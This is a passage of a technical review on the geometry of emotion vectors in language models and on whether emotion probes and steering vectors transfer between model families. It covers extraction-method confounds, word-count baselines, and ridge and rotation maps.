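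A model can therefore keep the broad arrangement of emotions but get the local detail wrong, and a single correlation over all pairs of emotions would not show this. In an earlier replication study, Hollowell writes that the main dimensions Reichman and colleagues found resemble valence and dominance (how much in control a person feels) and generalised across datasets, languages and model families. Hollowell also cites Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) for the finding that later layers represent emotion consistently across datasets.

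These findings make it unlikely that the broad pattern comes from one peculiar set of stories, and they are consistent with Xing and colleagues' results, in which valence was stable. They are weaker evidence about finer distinctions, such as whether guilt is closer to shame than to sadness. Comparing models on those distinctions would show whether they share more than a valence axis.

### Reading a passage and writing a story

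The extraction method can change the geometry more than the choice of texts. In the main comparison, Jeong recorded activations while models read passages. For the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, Jeong also recorded activations while the models wrote emotional stories of their own, and compared the resulting tables within each model:

| What changes within one model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
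|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories, both at 16 bits | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, both writing stories | 0.22 | 0.53 |

When both models read the same passages, their tables correlated at 0.74 or higher. Using the same method on two models from different families therefore gave far more similar tables than using two methods on either model alone.

The first row compares methods that differ in more than reading versus writing, although Jeong presents it as a clean test of that difference. For reading, Jeong took the last token of each passage, at the layer where the emotions were most distinct. For writing, Jeong took a token halfway through the story, at the model's middle layer, and formatted the prompt as a chat. The baseline for the reading vectors is the average of all 21 categories, while the baseline for the writing vectors is a set of neutral stories.

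The baseline alone can have a large effect, because Jeong measures cosines between vectors, and a cosine depends on the point the vectors are measured from. In the earlier four-emotion example, joy was at (2, 1), calm at (2, −1), fear at (−2, 1.5) and sadness at (−2, −1.5), measured from their average. Suppose neutral text is somewhat deactivated, at (0, −1.5). Measured from there, joy moves to (2, 2.5), calm to (2, 0.5), fear to (−2, 3) and sadness to (−2, 0). The distances between the four points don't change, but the cosine between joy and fear rises from −0.45 to 0.30, and the cosine between calm and sadness falls from −0.45 to −0.97. The RSA between the two cosine tables is only 0.74, although both describe the same points in the same model.

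For the writing method, Jeong collected 50 stories per emotion, ten from each of five prompts, but used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Unless something else in the prompt varied, the ten stories from each prompt would be identical, and each vector would be based on only five different stories. Averages over so few stories are noisy, which would lower every correlation.

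Mistral's results suggest such noise. Its reading table correlated at 0.41 with the table from 8-bit writing, but at only 0.09 with the table from 16-bit writing. The first comparison changes both the method and the precision, so we would expect it to score lower. One simple explanation is that the 16-bit writing table is unreliable and would correlate poorly with any other table. Splitting the stories in half and correlating the tables from the two halves would test this. The corresponding scores in Llama 3.1, 0.33 and 0.36, follow the expected order.

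In Claude, however, the vectors for a speaker's own emotion and for the other party's gave very similar tables, so a change of viewpoint doesn't have to change how the emotions relate to each other. For the low score between reading and writing, this is another reason to suspect the details of Jeong's procedure as much as the difference between the two tasks.

### Does 8-bit storage rearrange emotions?

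Many people round a language model's weights from 16 bits to 8 to halve the memory they take up. Jeong concludes from the second row of the table that this rounding can fundamentally rearrange the emotion geometry, at least in Mistral.

But the two versions of each model were writing stories, and they may have written different ones. Under greedy decoding, a tiny change in the scores can make the model choose a different word, and every later word depends on that choice. A correlation of 0.22 could therefore reflect different stories, with the geometry almost unchanged. Having both versions read the same fixed set of texts would separate the effect of different stories from a change in geometry.

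When the text is fixed, rounding appears to matter much less, though the evidence covers only 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Hollowell ran the same stories through three sizes of Gemma 2 in both formats, and the average cosine between the two versions of a story's vector was at least 0.999994. Switching to a different type of processor changed the vectors more than switching number formats did, but only by a few parts in a thousand.

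Jeong reports another contrast, with correlations of 0.02 and 0.03, as evidence that minor choices within the writing method can eliminate the agreement. Hollowell cites it as a reason to keep procedures identical across studies. That advice is good, but the contrast deserves no weight because Jeong's paper defines one of its two conditions inconsistently. The main text describes condition B as 8-bit writing, identical to condition D, while a figure caption describes it as 16-bit writing with different settings. If B and D were identical, they would have the same correlation with the 16-bit condition, but in Mistral the paper gives 0.02 for B and 0.22 for D.

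Even without that contrast, Jeong's tests show that it is unsafe to compare tables from two studies that used different methods. If one study's Llama and another's Mistral had a correlation of 0.3, we would learn almost nothing about the two families. The tests don't show whether the families would still resemble each other under the writing method. Jeong has the tables to check this, since Mistral and Llama 3.1 both wrote stories from the same prompts, but the paper doesn't report the correlation between the two models' tables.

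### What word counts can do without a model

The third possible source of agreement is the vocabulary of the texts. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* tests how much the words contribute before any layer of the model processes them. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the embedding tables of the six Gemma 2 models, averaging the fixed vectors of the words in each story and then applying Anthropic's subtraction and cleanup. These vectors don't reflect word order or context, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would have the same vector.

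Hollowell then repeated the held-out test on these vectors. In all thirty directed pairs of models, the predicted vector for each held-out emotion was closest to that emotion's real vector. The typical cosine between the predicted and real vectors was 0.94 to 0.96, only slightly below the 0.97 to 0.98 for vectors taken two-thirds of the way through the network.

A little algebra shows why this test is so easy to pass. Let *f*(*e*, *t*) be how much more often token *t* appears in the stories for emotion *e* than in the stories overall, and let *E*(*t*) be the token's vector in the embedding table. Before the cleanup, the emotion vector is:

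*v*(*e*) = Σ *f*(*e*, *t*) *E*(*t*), summed over all tokens *t*

The dot product of two emotion vectors is then a sum over pairs of tokens, each weighted by the dot product of the two tokens' vectors. Suppose the embedding table held nothing but random numbers. With *p* coordinates, a token's dot product with itself would be about *p*, and its dot product with another token would be only about √*p* in size, with a random sign. The mismatched pairs would mostly cancel, leaving:

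*v*(*e*) · *v*(*e*′) ≈ *p* × Σ *f*(*e*, *t*) *f*(*e*′, *t*)

The sum on the right measures how much the vocabularies of the two sets of stories overlap, and it contains nothing about the model. Two models with unrelated, random embedding tables would therefore have almost the same emotion geometry if they processed the same stories and split them into the same tokens. Their cosines would typically be off by about 1/√*p*, or 0.02 for the smallest Gemma 2 model. Real embedding tables add some information about meaning by giving related words similar vectors, but a high similarity score doesn't require it.

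In a stricter version of the test, Hollowell divided the 100 story topics into two fixed sets of 50 and built each model's vectors from a different set. As a baseline, Hollowell also matched the emotions by word counts, with no model or fitted map. The table below shows how often an emotion's own vector, or its own word counts, ranked first out of 171.

| What was compared | Emotions matched correctly |
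|---|---|
| Two models, same stories | 99–100% |
| Two models, random halves of the data | 92–97% |
| One model, different topics | 88–92% |
| Two models, different topics | 87–92% |
| Word counts, different topics | 88% |

Changing the topics reduced the score, but changing the model as well made almost no further difference. This matches what Xing and colleagues found with their stimuli. The models scored hardly any better than a baseline based on word counts. Removing single-word emotion names from the counts left the baseline's score unchanged, so that score didn't depend on the stories naming their emotions. Claude wrote all the stories, and probably used the same gestures and bodily sensations for a given emotion whatever the topic.

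*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) removed emotion names from its test passages and tested eight emotions in base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It distinguishes detecting that a text is emotional from identifying the emotion, and comparing emotion geometry depends on the second. But the samples were small, and removing emotion names only partly controls for vocabulary, because a passage without the word "afraid" can still contain "trembling" and "footsteps". Texts that change the emotion while keeping nearly all the words, like Anthropic's messages about different doses of Tylenol, are a better control.

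### How this changes the similarity scores

Hollowell's held-out test is still good evidence that the six models distinguish the 171 emotions in the same fine-grained way, but not that their layers compute emotion similarly. This is because the test succeeds 97% of the time even on vectors taken after the first layer. Hollowell reaches a similar conclusion and attributes much of the shared geometry to the vocabulary and the texts.

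This problem affects Jeong's scores less directly, because the embedding table's entry for a passage's last token, often a full stop, carries no information about the rest of the passage. Any information about the emotion must reach that token through the model's attention. But attention can roughly average the earlier words, so the vocabulary could still produce much of the agreement.

One way to find out would be to make a table of emotion distances from word counts and remove its contribution from the score between two models. If *r*ᴬᴮ is the correlation between the two models' tables, and *r*ᴬᵂ and *r*ᴮᵂ are their correlations with the word-count table, the partial correlation is:

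(*r*ᴬᴮ − *r*ᴬᵂ*r*ᴮᵂ) / √((1 − *r*ᴬᵂ²)(1 − *r*ᴮᵂ²))

In Jeong's study, models from different families correlate at 0.82 on average. If two models with that correlation each correlated with the word counts at 0.5, their partial correlation would be 0.76, and the words would explain little of the agreement. If each correlated with the word counts at 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.35. The calculation needs only the passages and the tables, and Jeong says the paper's release includes both.

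### What the layers add

The embedding tables don't contain everything that appears deeper in the network. Hollowell compared both sets of vectors with human ratings of 45 emotions:

| Correlation with human ratings, six Gemma 2 models | Embedding table | Two-thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, first component | 0.48–0.51 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Arousal, second component | 0.13–0.18 | 0.36–0.67 |

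The correlations with human ratings for both valence and arousal rose after the embedding table in every model. None of the six arousal correlations was statistically significant at the embedding table, so almost all of their later strength comes from the layers. Valence correlations were already moderate at the embedding table, and two other sets of human ratings showed the same contrast with weak arousal correlations.

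Older research on word vectors makes this contrast plausible. Hollis and Westbury (2016) studied vectors that a much simpler program learned from which words occur near each other. Hollowell notes that valence was among the leading components of those vectors, but arousal was not. This may be because whether "shaking" suggests high arousal depends a lot on the sentence around it, while "lovely" is pleasant in most contexts. Hollowell raises this explanation but has not tested it.

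The exact size of the increase is less certain. In the base 2B model, the arousal correlation was 0.50 at the chosen layer and 0.66 one layer later. The valence score at the embedding table also depends on the cleanup. Without the cleanup, the correlation was below 0.1 in the four smaller models.

This is better evidence of shared processing than the held-out test, because the layers of all six models move the emotions closer to human ratings than they are in the embedding tables. However, the six models are closely related. Apertus, which is from outside the family, provides a little support, as its first component had almost no correlation with valence until the second half of the network.

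### Emotion vectors on human-written text

Hollowell tested whether the geometry persists when the model reads something other than Claude's stories, using the base version of Gemma 2 27B with web text, books and chat logs. For each pair of emotions, Hollowell measured whether their vectors tended to be active on the same tokens, and compared the results with the cosines between the vectors. The two measures correlated at 0.91 over all 14,535 pairs, and still at 0.89 or higher after Hollowell removed differences between documents or left out the tokens with the strongest activations.

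The vectors also did more than detect emotion words. When a document contained the word for a vector's emotion, the vector was most active on that word only 6.1% of the time. This isn't entirely reassuring, because at least 52% of the vectors were most active on tokens with no conceptual content of their own.

The 0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it follows from how activity is calculated. A vector's activity on a token is its dot product with the token's activation. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two vectors' activity would equal the cosine between them on any text, including computer code or random words. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a close match isn't guaranteed, but we would need the same calculation on unemotional text to tell how much of the match is related to emotion. The test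 also covers only one model, and only the 723 documents that activated the vectors most strongly.

The studies of Reddit comments avoid this difficulty because they used human writing. They still found a valence axis in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, which is hard to attribute to patterns in machine-written stories. Arousal was again less consistent. Hollowell also cites Choi and Weber's study as showing similar representations in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, although that study used activations from classification prompts rather than emotion vectors.

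## Can an emotion probe built on one model read another?

A probe that distinguishes positive from negative text keeps most of its accuracy on another model family once researchers translate it into that family's coordinates. No published study seems to have tested this with probes for several distinct emotions, such as fear, anger and guilt, so the sentiment results are the nearest evidence for those.

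One way to translate a probe is to describe each text by its angles to a fixed set of reference texts, which every model has also read, instead of by its coordinates in a particular model. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested this method in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* on factual questions, safety and mathematics, but not on emotion. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. Transferred probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC on average.

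### Fitting a map on neutral text

Most researchers fit a transfer map instead, which predicts one model's activations from another's. They run the same texts through models A and B, record a list of numbers from each, and find the matrix *M* and offset *b* that minimise:

Σ ‖*h*ᴮ(*x*) − *Mh*ᴬ(*x*) − *b*‖² + *α*‖*M*‖², summed over the texts *x*

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is the penalty that makes this a ridge regression. For two models with 4,096-dimensional activations, *M* has almost 17 million entries, and the activations hardly vary along many directions in the training texts. Without the penalty, the regression would fit noise in those directions.

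Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, using each one both in full and cut in half. They chose *α* by testing the predictions on 3,200 other texts. They fitted the maps without using sentiment labels or the probe, so the same map can be used for any concept. This also avoids a problem with fitting a rotation to the emotion vectors themselves, where the fitting may itself produce a good match.

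Even "neutral" text such as Wikipedia varies in pleasantness, since it describes both massacres and weddings. A map between two models can learn how their representations of pleasantness correspond only if its training sentences vary in this way.

### A probe and a steering vector need different rules

A steering vector *δ* is a change to model A's activations. To find the corresponding change in model B, we map the activations before and after the change and subtract:

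(*M*(*h*ᴬ + *δ*) + *b*) − (*Mh*ᴬ + *b*) = *Mδ*

The offset cancels, so a steering vector simply goes forward through the map.

A probe *w* turns activations into a score, *w*·*h*ᴬ. When model B reads a text, there is no *h*ᴬ to score, so we have to estimate it from *h*ᴮ. This takes a second map in the opposite direction, *h*ᴬ ≈ *Nh*ᴮ + *c*. Substituting it into the score gives:

*w*·*h*ᴬ ≈ *w*·(*Nh*ᴮ + *c*) = (*N*ᵀ*w*)·*h*ᴮ + *w*·*c*

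The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect how the probe ranks them. The probe for model B is therefore *N*ᵀ*w*, the original probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. Sadeghi and Becker took both rules from *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025).

If B is a rotated copy of A, the two rules give the same answer. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so transposing the inverse of *M* gives back *M*. For example, a 90-degree rotation takes the direction (1, 1) to (−1, 1) under either rule.

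Steering vectors and probes convert differently when the map stretches an axis. In the earlier example with four emotions, the first number is valence and the second is arousal. Suppose model B stores arousal on a scale three times as large. The direction (1, 1), for pleasant and activated, then becomes (1, 3) as a steering vector but (1, 1/3) as a probe.

| Emotion | Model A | Score in A | Model B | Score in B, probe rule | Score in B, steering rule |
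|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (2, 1) | 3 | (2, 3) | 3 | 11 |
| Calm | (2, −1) | 1 | (2, −3) | 1 | −7 |
| Fear | (−2, 1.5) | −0.5 | (−2, 4.5) | −0.5 | 11.5 |
| Sadness | (−2, −1.5) | −3.5 | (−2, −4.5) | −3.5 | −15.5 |

The probe rule reproduces every score. The steering rule gives arousal too much weight, so fear scores higher than joy. The opposite mistake, steering B with (1, 1/3), would raise arousal by only a ninth of the intended amount.

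The choice of rule matters in real models too. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes to Gemma-3-12B with the steering rule, the probes kept between −10% and 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. With the probe rule, they kept 86% to 91%.

### Sentiment and truthfulness in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer about 44% of the way through each. They studied sentiment with 2,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative, and truthfulness with 5,882 true and false answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

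Each concept had two kinds of direction, a steering vector and a probe. The steering vector was the mean difference, which is the average activation on positive reviews (or true answers) minus the average on negative ones (or false answers). The probe was the mean difference adjusted to give less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot.

To measure steering on sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and recorded how much the vector shifted the odds from negative to positive words. For truthfulness, they measured how much the vector changed the model's preference for the true answer over the likeliest false one. They compared vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no vector could score higher just because it had a larger overall effect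 on the model.

With three models there are six ways to choose a source and a target, which makes twelve pairs across the two concepts. The results are relative to the target model's own probe or mean difference:

| | Sentiment | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Above-chance AUROC kept by the transferred probe | 86–91% | 81–91% |
| Steering effect kept by the transferred mean difference | 65–93% | 44–69% |
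| Variance the map explains in the concept's texts | 23–47% | 13–26% |

The transferred probe kept a larger share than the transferred mean difference in eleven of the twelve pairs. The exception was sentiment from Llama to Qwen, where steering with the mean difference kept 93% and the probe kept 89%.

### Do probes really transfer better than steering vectors?

The evidence that probes transfer is stronger than the evidence that they transfer better than steering vectors. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to count a share of at least 80% as strong and one below 50% as weak. All twelve transferred probes were strong by this standard. But nine of the twelve steering results fell between the two thresholds, so those pairs counted as inconclusive. Steering was strong in two of the other three pairs and weak in only one.

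The probe percentages also look high partly because AUROC can't go above 1. The best native probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, and this close to 1, a large loss of separation lowers the score only a little. Separation can be measured as *d*′, the distance between the two classes' average scores in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC = Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 then has a *d*′ of 2.66. Losing a third of that lowers its AUROC only to about 0.90, which still counts as keeping 84% of its above-chance performance.

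Measured by *d*′, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79%. They still did better than steering in all six pairs for truthfulness, but in only three of the six for sentiment. The advantage of probes is therefore doubtful for sentiment, which is closer to emotion than truthfulness is.

Some of the steering loss may also come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in new neutral sentences, but much less in the reviews and answers. A transferred vector could therefore fail because the map is inaccurate on reviews, even if the two models represent sentiment in corresponding ways. The twelve pairs also aren't independent, since one unusual model would affect four of the six pairs for each concept.

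### Why the best probe is not the best steering direction

A good probe avoids noisy directions, even if the concept changes the values along them. Suppose positive and negative reviews differ by 3 on average on each of two coordinates. The first coordinate also depends on what the review is about, so its standard deviation within each class is 3. The second depends on little besides sentiment, and its standard deviation within each class is 1.

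A probe along the mean difference, (3, 3), weights both coordinates equally and has an AUROC of 0.91. The best probe divides each difference by the variance of its coordinate, giving (3/9, 3/1). This points the same way as (1, 9) and has an AUROC of 0.99. It gives the first coordinate little weight because that coordinate's high variance makes it a poor predictor of sentiment.

There is no reason to ignore the first coordinate when steering. Both coordinates are higher by 3 on average in positive reviews, and later layers may respond to both. Adding a multiple of (1, 9) would change the second coordinate nine times as much as the first, producing activations unlike those of a typical positive review. In general, the best probe is proportional to *Σ*⁻¹*Δμ*, where *Δμ* is the mean difference and *Σ* describes how activations vary within a class. It points in the same direction as *Δμ* only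 in special cases, such as when that variation is equal in all directions.

Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions ranging from a heavily adjusted probe to the plain mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the adjusted direction near the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

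For sentiment, the best probe had 76% to 100% of the mean difference's steering effect when it had read up to 120 words of each review and the steering prompts contained 24 words. When the researchers used the short prompts for both reading and steering, the same degree of adjustment gave only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect.

Emotion vectors made with Anthropic's recipe are mean differences, so they may be better suited to steering than to detection. In Gemma-3-12B, the mean-difference vector for sentiment steered the model well but had an AUROC of only 0.63 as a probe, compared with 0.98 for the adjusted version. So a weak reading from such a vector doesn't show that the model represents the emotion poorly. Anthropic's cleanup step probably helps with detection, because it removes directions in which neutral text varies a lot.

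The results for Gemma also show that a low cosine after mapping can be misleading. The sentiment vectors mapped from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker attribute the low cosines to directions unrelated to sentiment, which account for most of the length of Gemma's vector. The transferred vectors point away from those directions but align with Gemma's adjusted vectors.

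### Giving the map the right texts

A map between two models can only transfer features that vary in its training texts. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues showed this in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), using eleven instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They transferred three tools between all 110 ordered pairs of models: a direction that makes models refuse requests, a direction that picks out correct answers, and a sentiment probe.

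The sentiment probe was the difference between the mean representations of 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews. It was tested on 500 other reviews, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Texts used to fit the map | Accuracy of the transferred probe |
|---|---|
| 600 maths problems | 57.5% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 81.7% |
| The same questions and 256 unlabelled Yelp reviews | 88.6% |
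| The same questions and 256 unlabelled film reviews | 89.6% |

The target models' own probes averaged 89.5% accuracy, so a few hundred unlabelled reviews were enough to recover all the accuracy lost in transfer. Random directions scored within three percentage points of chance.

The penalty in ridge regression explains the pattern. If the two models correspond linearly, the map shrinks each direction to *s*/(*s* + *λ*) of its correct length on average, where *s* is the sum of squared variation in the training texts along that direction and *λ* is the size of the penalty. A direction keeps nearly its full length when *s* is much larger than *λ*, and shrinks to zero when the texts don't vary along it at all. Maths problems vary little in sentiment, so a map fitted on them loses most of the sentiment probe.

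Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a coverage score, the share of a probe's length that remains after the shrinkage. For the sentiment probe, it was 0.30 with the maths problems, 0.63 with the ordinary questions and 0.90 with the film reviews added. Calculating the score doesn't require labels from the target model, so researchers can check a map before relying on it. It's a rough guide, since its rank correlation with the sentiment probe's success was only 0.45 across all maps and pairs of models.

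Armstrong and colleagues found that maps fitted on one subject explained 48% of the variance in new texts on that subject, but on other subjects they did worse than predicting the average. This may also be why Sadeghi and Becker's maps fitted the reviews so poorly.

Adding even ten unlabelled reviews to the text used to fit the map helped. A probe transferred through that map was 3.6 points less accurate than the target model's own probe, while a probe trained in the target on ten labelled reviews was 12.7 points less accurate. The probe also transferred between base and instruction-tuned models, keeping 93% to 101% of its above-chance accuracy when the map was fitted on text that included reviews. When the map was fitted only on ordinary questions, the probe kept just 48% between base models.

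Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, went further and fitted their maps entirely on the texts used to train the classifier. They worked with embedding models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Cohere, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. A sentiment classifier built on one model was 91.7% to 93.7% accurate on another model's mapped output and 93.0% to 94.5% accurate on its own model's output. They conclude from a separate analysis of layers that models are compatible only in the last one or two layers. That can't be right for probes, because Sadeghi and Becker's probes transferred well from less than halfway through the model.

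Armstrong and colleagues' probe works when carried forward through the map, even though this looks like the wrong rule, because the probe is a mean difference. Mapping the source model's reviews forward and subtracting the two averages gives an estimate of the target's own mean difference, which was a good sentiment probe in nearly all of their models. The same method would give a poor probe in Gemma-3-12B, however good the map, because Gemma's own mean difference barely detects sentiment. Consistent with this, Sadeghi and Becker found that a mean difference carried by the steering rule detected the concept about as well as the target's own mean difference, while one carried by the probe rule detected it about as well as it had in the source model.

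### A rotation can do better than a closer fit

Ridge regression shrinks some directions more than others, which can distort a probe. A Procrustes rotation avoids this. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) compared the two approaches on six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. Ridge maps predicted the target model's activations on neutral text more accurately than rotations did, but probes transferred through them performed worse, even with up to 20,000 sentences for the fit.

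With rotations fitted on only 600 neutral sentences, mean-difference probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC on three tasks, including recognising unsafe prompts, and 86% on TruthfulQA.

Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that the better map depends on the pair of models. For sentiment between Llama and Qwen, or from Gemma into either of them, probes kept 93% to 95% of their performance with a rotation and 89% to 91% with ridge maps. From Llama into Gemma, they kept 57% with a rotation and 86% with a ridge map, and from Qwen into Gemma, 76% and 91%. Gemma's activations at that layer are about 1,000 times as large as Qwen's and 4,000 times as large as Llama's. A uniform difference in scale wouldn't matter, but a rotation can't correct for the difference if some directions are stretched far more than others.

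Alpman and Altun also found that their probes transferred well when detecting a property of the text, but less well when predicting what the model itself would do. When the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, the AUROC of one type of probe fell from 0.82 to 0.62 after transfer, partly because the models often changed their answers on different prompts. A frustration monitor would also have to predict the model's own behaviour, not just detect anger in a story, and Gemma-3 27B and Qwen differ greatly in how often they express frustration. Good transfer on stories therefore wouldn't guarantee that a frustration monitor built on Qwen would work on Gemma.

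### Uneven transfer within one family

Chen and colleagues found that even within a model family, how well transfer works depends on the concept. They paired models of different sizes within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. For each pair, they trained the forward and reverse maps together, adding a penalty when mapping activations to the other model and back didn't return the originals.

Probes transferred well between Pythia models of different sizes. On average over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter model was about as accurate on the mapped activations of the 160-million-parameter model as that model's own probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a sentiment probe moved from the 70-million to the 410-million-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.885 for the larger model's own probe.

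Steering transferred less consistently. Chen and colleagues made vectors that switch a model's replies from English to another European language and moved them between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The transferred vectors worked on average, but for some languages they did about as well as the target model's own vector, and for others they had almost no effect. Vectors for more common languages tended to work better. The results were uneven even though the two models share a tokenizer and both learned from the same larger model.

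They found a similar split among the features that sparse autoencoders identify. Features for sentence structure, such as one that detects the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. If emotions behave like this, a high average over 171 emotion vectors could hide dozens that transfer badly, so researchers would need to report results for each emotion separately.

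### From sentiment to separate emotions

A sentiment probe only has to separate pleasant from unpleasant text. Emotion vectors differ most along this axis in the models that Anthropic and Hollowell studied, so it's probably the easiest emotional distinction to transfer. A probe for guilt has to respond more to guilt than to shame or sadness, which are equally unpleasant.

The shrinkage in ridge maps would make telling similar emotions apart harder. Suppose the guilt vector is (−3, 1) and the shame vector is (−3, −1), where the first number is valence and the second is whatever separates the two emotions. Their cosine is 0.8. If the neutral texts vary a lot in valence, with *s* ten times *λ*, the map keeps 91% of the first number. If they hardly vary in the second dimension, with *s* a tenth of *λ*, it keeps 9% of the second number. The mapped vectors are then about (−2.73, 0.09) and (−2.73,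 −0.09), with a cosine of 0.998. Both would still detect unpleasant text, but it would be very hard to tell guilt from shame. Adding unlabelled emotional stories to the map's training texts should reduce the problem, as film reviews did for sentiment.

Hollowell's held-out tests in Gemma 2 show that a map can preserve such distinctions, but Hollowell fitted those maps on other emotion vectors and only within one model family. Xing and colleagues transferred six emotion vectors between architectures, using rotations fitted on images without emotion labels, but they used the vectors to steer models that process both images and text. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) found nearly perfect empathy probes within Phi-3, Qwen and a version of Llama, but little agreement between models. It didn't fit a map between them, so it shows little about whether the probes could transfer.

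The missing experiment is fairly simple. Researchers could fit a map between Llama and Gemma on neutral text and unlabelled stories, use it to transfer a probe for each emotion, and count how often the right probe scores highest on new stories. Scoring the unpleasant emotions separately would show whether the map carries more than valence. The new stories should also come from a different writer, so shared vocabulary can't explain a success.

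## Can an emotion steering vector from one model steer another?

An emotion steering vector from one model can steer another, at least for six basic emotions in models that read both text and images. Xing and colleagues rotated emotion vectors from one model into another model's coordinates. Between unrelated models, the rotated vectors had about 50% to 90% of the effect of the second model's own vectors. For text-only models, the evidence on individual emotions is much weaker and covers only happiness and fear.

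### From Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL

The researchers showed Qwen3-VL photographs of 283 faces from AffectNet. For each one, they asked "How does this person feel?", began the model's answer with "They feel" and recorded the probability of seven possible next words: angry, disgusted, afraid, happy, sad, surprised and neutral. Qwen3-VL had already labelled all 283 faces correctly, and none of them had been used to build the vectors.

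To steer the model, they added an emotion vector to the residual stream at every image token, two-thirds of the way through the network. Its norm was half the average norm of the residual stream at that layer. They did this for each of the six emotions, then averaged the change in log-probability for the matching emotion and, separately, for the other five.

Before alignment, Ministral-3's vectors had a cosine similarity of zero with Qwen3-VL's, so they first had to be mapped into Qwen3-VL's activation space. The researchers ran the same 3,000 pictures through both models and used Procrustes alignment to find the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations. They fitted one rotation on neutral faces from AffectNet and another on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs. Neither fit used the emotion vectors or their labels. Because the maps are rotations, probes and steering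 vectors are mapped in the same way.

| Vector added to Qwen3-VL | Cosine with its own vector | Matching emotion | Other five emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL's own | 1 | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| Ministral-3's, unmapped | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ministral-3's, random rotation | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Random, at right angles to Qwen3-VL's own | 0.00 | +0.27 | +0.09 |
| Ministral-3's, neutral-face rotation | 0.70 | +4.11 | −0.77 |
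| Ministral-3's, ImageNet rotation | 0.47 | +3.33 | −0.45 |

In natural logarithms, an increase of 4.11 multiplies a probability by about 60 and an increase of 3.33 by about 28, compared with about 140 for Qwen3-VL's own vectors. Subtracting the vectors lowered the matching emotion's log probability by 3.73 with the neutral-face rotation and by 2.85 with the ImageNet one.

The random rotation is an informative control because it preserves every angle among Ministral-3's six emotion vectors. The rotated vectors still have almost no effect on Qwen3-VL because they point in the wrong directions for that model. Two models can therefore have matching emotion geometry without their vectors being interchangeable, and the map also has to align the vectors' directions with those of the target model.

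The mapped vectors also seem to encode more than valence, because the competing emotions fell on average. Four of the six emotions are unpleasant, so an anger vector that encoded only unpleasantness would also raise disgust, fear and sadness. Separate scores for each pair of emotions would show this more directly.

Using more pictures improved the map. The average cosine after mapping rose from 0.38 with 100 neutral faces to 0.70 with 3,000. For ImageNet pictures, it rose from 0.14 to 0.47. More pictures might help further, since 3,000 leave at least 1,097 of the 4,096 dimensions undetermined.

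Neutral faces probably work better because they vary along more of the directions that matter for reading faces, and even a neutral face can look slightly stern or amused. They also came from the same collection as the emotion vectors and the test images. The ImageNet result is therefore more convincing, despite its lower score.

### Other pairs of models, and vectors from stories

Xing and colleagues repeated the test in both directions between all three of their main models. The next table gives the effect on the matching emotion as a share of what the target model's own vectors achieved:

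| Source and target | Unmapped | Neutral-face rotation | ImageNet rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL | 1% | 83% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL to Ministral-3 | 5% | 89% | 67% |
| Ministral-3 to InternVL3.5 | 2% | 69% | 53% |
| InternVL3.5 to Ministral-3 | 0% | 71% | 52% |
| InternVL3.5 to Qwen3-VL | 97% | 90% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL to InternVL3.5 | 96% | 90% | 72% |

The last two rows differ because these two models are related and already share most of their coordinates. Their vectors work without a map, and mapping only weakened them, even when the neutral-face rotation raised the cosine from 0.71 to 0.83.

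The models also differ greatly in how easily they can be steered, which these percentages don't show. Ministral-3's own vectors raised the matching emotion by only 1.29, about a quarter of the effect in Qwen3-VL at the same relative strength. The 89% in the second row is a share of that smaller effect.

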